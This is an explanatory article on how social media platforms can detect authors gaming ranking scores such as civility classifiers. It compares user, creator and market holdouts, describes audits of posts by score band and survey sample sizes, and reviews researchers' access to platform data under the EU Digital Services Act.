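To detect gaming with a survey question, a platform has to keep that question out of ranking entirely. Withholding only some readers' answers isn't enough, because if authors have learned to write posts that readers call "worth your time", the readers whose answers were withheld will probably call them that too. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues held, five of the seven platforms already used surveys of this kind in ranking, so they can no longer use those questions as an outside check.

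The choice of survey question also matters. Several platforms have tried different wordings to find questions whose answers agree with their existing quality scores. A question chosen for that reason is unlikely to reveal where the scores are wrong. Another weakness of "worth your time" is that nearly everyone answers 4 or 5 out of 5. YouTube has used a scale that runs up to "absolutely outstanding", which leaves more room for answers to rise or fall.

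A platform can also hold out a random group of creators by ranking them without the score, or hold out some countries by leaving them on the old ranking.

### What a user holdout misses

Authors write for the platform as a whole and don't know which of their readers are in the holdout. If they change their posts to suit the new ranking, both groups of readers see the changed posts.

Suppose human readers would judge half of all posts about the library closure to be fair, and the old ranking shows fair and unfair posts equally often. The new ranking shows only posts with a high civility score. 80% of fair posts and 20% of unfair posts get a high score. Out of 100 posts, the new ranking shows 40 fair ones and 10 unfair ones, so 80% of the new feed is fair. The table adds two possible situations a year later.

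| Situation | Fair posts in the holdout's feed | Fair posts in the new feed | Difference between groups | Change from the feed before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 50% | 80% | +30 points | +30 points |
| Unfair authors reword until 80% of their posts score high | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Half the fair authors stop making the effort, and 40% of unfair posts score high | 25% | 40% | +15 points | −10 points |

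The holdout reveals the problem in the second row, because the new ranking no longer selects better posts than the old one. In the third row, it wrongly suggests that the launch helped readers. The new ranking still selects somewhat better posts than the old one, but from a much worse supply, and its readers are worse off than before the launch.

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe the problem in general terms:

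bias = difference measured in the experiment − effect of switching the whole platform

In the third row, if nothing else has changed, the bias is 15 − (−10) = 25 points. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the game platform Roblox, expect the bias usually to be in the opposite direction, making a new ranking look worse than it is, because creators haven't yet adapted to it. For example, a new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before launch but had a positive effect afterwards, perhaps because creators had redesigned their thumbnails to fit. They report similar results for changes to ranking weights, but give no figures for either case.

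One recommended stage of testing gives half of users the new ranking, to see whether its effect grows as more people get it. A shrinking effect would be a warning sign of gaming. But both groups still see posts by the same authors, so comparing them can miss a decline in those posts that affects both.

Facebook may have missed such a decline after its 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). It surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months. But both groups could follow the same publishers and political parties, some of which later said the ranking had pushed them toward worse or more negative posts. Any harm from those posts would have affected both groups, so comparing them would not have shown it.

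### Holding out creators and countries

A creator holdout can show whether the reward changes what people write. If rewarded creators start adding polite phrases and held-out creators don't, the reward is the likely cause. But creators copy each other and follow the same advice about what works, so the held-out group may start adding the phrases too.

The two groups also compete for places in the feed. Suppose 100 creators compete for 20 places, and a civility bonus for half of them wins that half 15. Rewarded creators have a 30% chance of a place and held-out creators 10%, so the bonus seems to triple a creator's reach. If all 100 got the bonus, they would still share 20 places, and their average chance would be 20%. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) describes this crowding out as a source of bias in experiments on creators. In a test for gaming, held-out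 creators might post less or try other tricks because they have lost readers.

A market holdout deals with most of these problems, because local authors in a held-out country have little reason to write for a score that their readers' feeds don't use. The platform can therefore use it to detect a decline in the supply of posts. If the share of fair posts fell from 50% to 25% in countries with the new ranking and from 50% to 45% in the others, the platform could attribute about 20 points of the fall to the ranking.

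But there are few countries to compare, and each has its own elections and scandals. There are 20 ways to assign six countries to two rankings, three to each. Even if every country with the new ranking did worse than every country without it, a split that clean in either direction would happen by chance one time in ten. With four countries on each ranking, it would happen one time in 35. Having millions of users in each country doesn't help, since a national scandal affects them all at once.

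Countries may also share a ranking model. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a field experiment that assigned treatment by country and recommended more recent content to treated users. Control users also began to consume more recent content, although their algorithm had not changed. The treated users' activity had become training data for the system that served both groups. A held-out country therefore needs a model trained on separate data, which Zheng and Zhao say can be prohibitively expensive on a large platform.

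### An audit by score band

A platform can look for gaming more directly by checking whether people still agree with the score. For a civility score, an audit could work like this:

1. Before the launch, the auditor settles on a question, such as the one about fairness, and recruits raters from both sides of local politics.
2. The auditor divides the score range into five bands and draws the same number of posts from each, once before the launch and again a year later.
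3. The auditor removes the scores, dates, authors' names and like counts, and mixes the old and new posts together.
4. Five raters judge each post without knowing its score or whether it came before or after the launch. The majority decides whether it is fair.
5. The auditor works out the share of fair posts in each band for each period, and checks whether the link between score and judgement has weakened.
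6. If the platform has held out a market, the auditor repeats the comparison there, in case the news has made people everywhere less fair.

The results might look like these invented ones:

| Civility score | Judged fair before launch | Judged fair a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 35% | 33% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 65% | 52% |
| 0.8–1 | 80% | 56% |

The gap between the top and bottom bands has narrowed from 60 points to 36, so a high score is much less informative about a post than it was. By reading the unfair posts in the top band, the auditor would learn which tricks authors were using.

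A fall in every band would be less worrying. If every author added the same polite sentence, all scores would rise and the posts in each band would be less fair than before, but the ranker would still put posts in the same order. This is like the contest between two equally skilled authors, whose gaming cancels out.

The sample should include posts that hardly anyone saw. Cunningham and colleagues warn that posts that reached a feed give a misleading picture of how quality relates to engagement, because the ranker has already selected them on both. The same problem arises with civility, because an uncivil post gets into the feed only if something else about it gave it a high total score. If the classifier has changed during the year, the auditor should also rescore all the posts with the original version, to separate changes in the classifier from changes in what people write.

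Such an audit takes fairly little work. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 72% in one band, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 440 posts from each period. Five bands and two periods therefore require about 4,400 posts. At five judgements per post, that is 22,000 judgements, or about 370 hours of work if each takes a minute.

### Why a second classifier is a weak check

Replacing the raters with a second classifier would cost even less, but if both classifiers learned from the same labels, they would share any mistakes in those labels. For example, if the raters for Jigsaw's bridging attributes missed condescension toward conservatives, a second classifier trained on their labels would probably miss it too.

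Gaming can make the two classifiers agree more even as it makes them less accurate. Suppose fairness, as a careful panel would judge it, has a variance of 1. Both classifiers share an error from the labels with a variance of 1, and each adds its own error with a variance of 0.5. The errors are unrelated to fairness and to each other. The classifiers then have a correlation of 0.80 with each other and 0.63 with the panel. If authors exploit the shared error until its variance reaches 3, the classifiers' correlation with each other rises to 0.89, while their correlation with the panel falls to 0.47. An auditor who checked only whether the classifiers agreed would conclude that the score had improved.

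A second classifier can still catch mistakes that only the first one makes, such as missing a misspelt insult. New labels from different raters would make it more useful. But some harm doesn't show in the text. Cunningham and colleagues point out that whether a message feels like harassment can depend on the relationship between sender and recipient, so a platform also has to ask users about their experiences.

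### How many people a survey needs

The audit of posts can't show whether readers are better off, and surveys that can show it need far more people. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level, the number in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.03, close to the average reduction in polarization that Stray and colleagues found, this comes to about 17,400 people per group.

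Adjusting for baseline answers reduces the required sample, because a person's earlier answers predict much of their later ones. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 brings it down to about 8,900 completed surveys per group. If only 22% of people stayed to the end, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the platform would have to recruit about 40,000 per group.

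Pooling five rankers in one test against a single control group requires 17,400 treated people in total, or about 3,500 per ranker, instead of 17,400 for each. But the result is an average, so it won't show which of the five has stopped working.

Detecting that gaming has halved the effect takes far more people. A platform that surveyed different people each time would need about 140,000 per group in each survey to tell an effect of 0.03 at launch from one of 0.015 a year later. Baseline data with the same correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve that number. A very large platform could run such a survey, but a feed like MySky, with 60,000 users, could not. Most platforms would therefore do better to audit posts for gaming and use surveys to check that the score helped readers in the first place.

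### What platforms' own holdouts have found

Cunningham and colleagues collected results from several platforms' holdouts, many of them from leaked or published company documents.

| Platform | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | A group whose ranking used fewer quality scores | More activity after a month (about 0.4% more posts viewed), but less after two years |
| YouTube | Lower ranking for "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, but up after three months |
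| Facebook | MSI ranking against a holdout, 2018 | 0.5% more people reporting the highest satisfaction |
| Instagram | Recent product changes against a holdout, 2020 | Less severe bullying reported, but no less of it |
| Twitter | A group with a chronological feed since 2016 | About 38% fewer posts viewed a day, with an 8% higher rate of "marginally abusive" ones |

The first two results are good evidence for long holdouts. A team that judged quality scores after a few weeks would have concluded that the scores reduced activity, although they later increased it. Facebook's result reversed sometime between one month and two years, so even the 12 months proposed in *Better Feeds* might have been too short to show the reversal.

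These results provide little evidence about gaming, because the groups consisted of viewers and most of the results concern activity. The first Facebook result probably also understates the effect of the quality scores. The scores for clickbait and for pages full of adverts made the most difference, and users whose feeds were ranked without them still saw posts by authors who had reason to avoid both.

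Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically shifted broader outcomes, such as well-being or polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works", because reducing unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers is easier than raising general well-being.

### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can test some things without a platform's help. Piccardi and colleagues did not need X's permission to use their browser extension. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that used survey answers and found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse. According to Northwestern University (2026), researchers cut exposure to toxic posts on Bluesky, whose open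 design lets anyone build a feed, without making the platform less enjoyable. That experiment lasted two months, and its participants leaned left.

None of these methods changes what authors in general are rewarded for. MySky does so on a small scale, but to study it, an auditor would need to record baseline scores before Perspective API closes.

Researchers depend on the law to learn what happens inside the largest platforms. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) summarises the European Union's rules for platforms that at least 10% of its population visits monthly, which have included Reddit since August 2026. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their algorithms, pay for independent audits and give researchers data, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't require holdouts, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that regulators should treat them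 as a leading way to assess risk and that auditors should check how platforms build them.

*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that oversees many of the largest platforms, describes two ways researchers can get data. They can ask a platform directly for public posts. For anything else, a national regulator has to vet them and make the request on their behalf. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of what vetted researchers may request, including data on recommendations and the results of tests of new features, and says that commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal.

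In principle, a researcher could ask for holdout results and for the scores needed to audit posts by band. But a platform that never ran a holdout can answer that the data doesn't exist. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, points out that researchers also have to name the data they want without knowing what platforms collect. The regulation asks platforms to publish catalogues of their data, which should help, though the catalogues don't have to be complete.

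This system has been slow to start. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports on a team that requested TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the official portal opened. The team learned on 19 February that it had failed on five of seven counts, including proof of its independence from commercial interests. In May, the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) still described efforts to launch the first requests. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* said the Irish regulator's first formal request to a platform was expected soon.

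Researchers have had trouble getting access even to public posts. X's €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act was partly for failing to provide that access, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On and What to Expect*. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) argues that British researchers are poorly placed to judge whether new safety measures work, now that X has ended free research access and Meta has closed its CrowdTangle tool.

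The platforms' own reports don't supply the missing evidence. Scott and Jahangir found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) that this year's risk assessments and audits concentrate on child safety and generative AI, and don't address whether platforms are keeping users safe. Auditors sometimes contradict a company. For example, Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but Pornhub still refuses to introduce site-wide age verification.

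### Cost, delay and a new target

Holdouts take a lot of work to maintain because the platform has to keep the old system running beside the new one. Statsig, which sells software for experiments, warns in *Don't be a Holdout holdout* that a badly designed holdout can delay a team's next attempt by three to six months. Some features also can't be withheld from individual users because they work only if other people have them too.

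Holdouts are slow. If a platform waits a year for results, a gamed score stays in place for that year. The audit of posts can run every month, but its raters judge the posts, not how reading them affects people. Holdouts also raise a question of fairness. If the new ranking is better, the held-out users get a worse feed for a year, and in a market holdout those users are a whole country.

The hardest objection to answer is that an outside measure, such as a held-back survey, may also become a target, and Goodhart's law would then apply to it too. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies already set goals for their teams using results measured against a holdout group. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants published results to serve as targets too, because companies would then design for satisfied users to avoid looking bad.

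This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a ranking, none of which has any effect, compares each with its own control group, and launches the one with the best result on the held-back survey. With 17,400 people in each group, the winner will on average appear to help by 0.02 standard deviations, two-thirds of the effect the survey was designed to detect. A second survey of new people would expose the mistake, provided the team didn't use it to choose among the versions again.

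Authors would find a held-back survey harder to exploit than a classifier, because they would have to please a random sample of readers. The greater risk is that the company's own teams learn which changes improve the survey results. Someone outside those teams could choose the question, keep it secret from them, and replace it from time to time. But auditors need answers to the same question from before and after a launch, so a platform that replaces the question has to ask the old and new ones together for a while.
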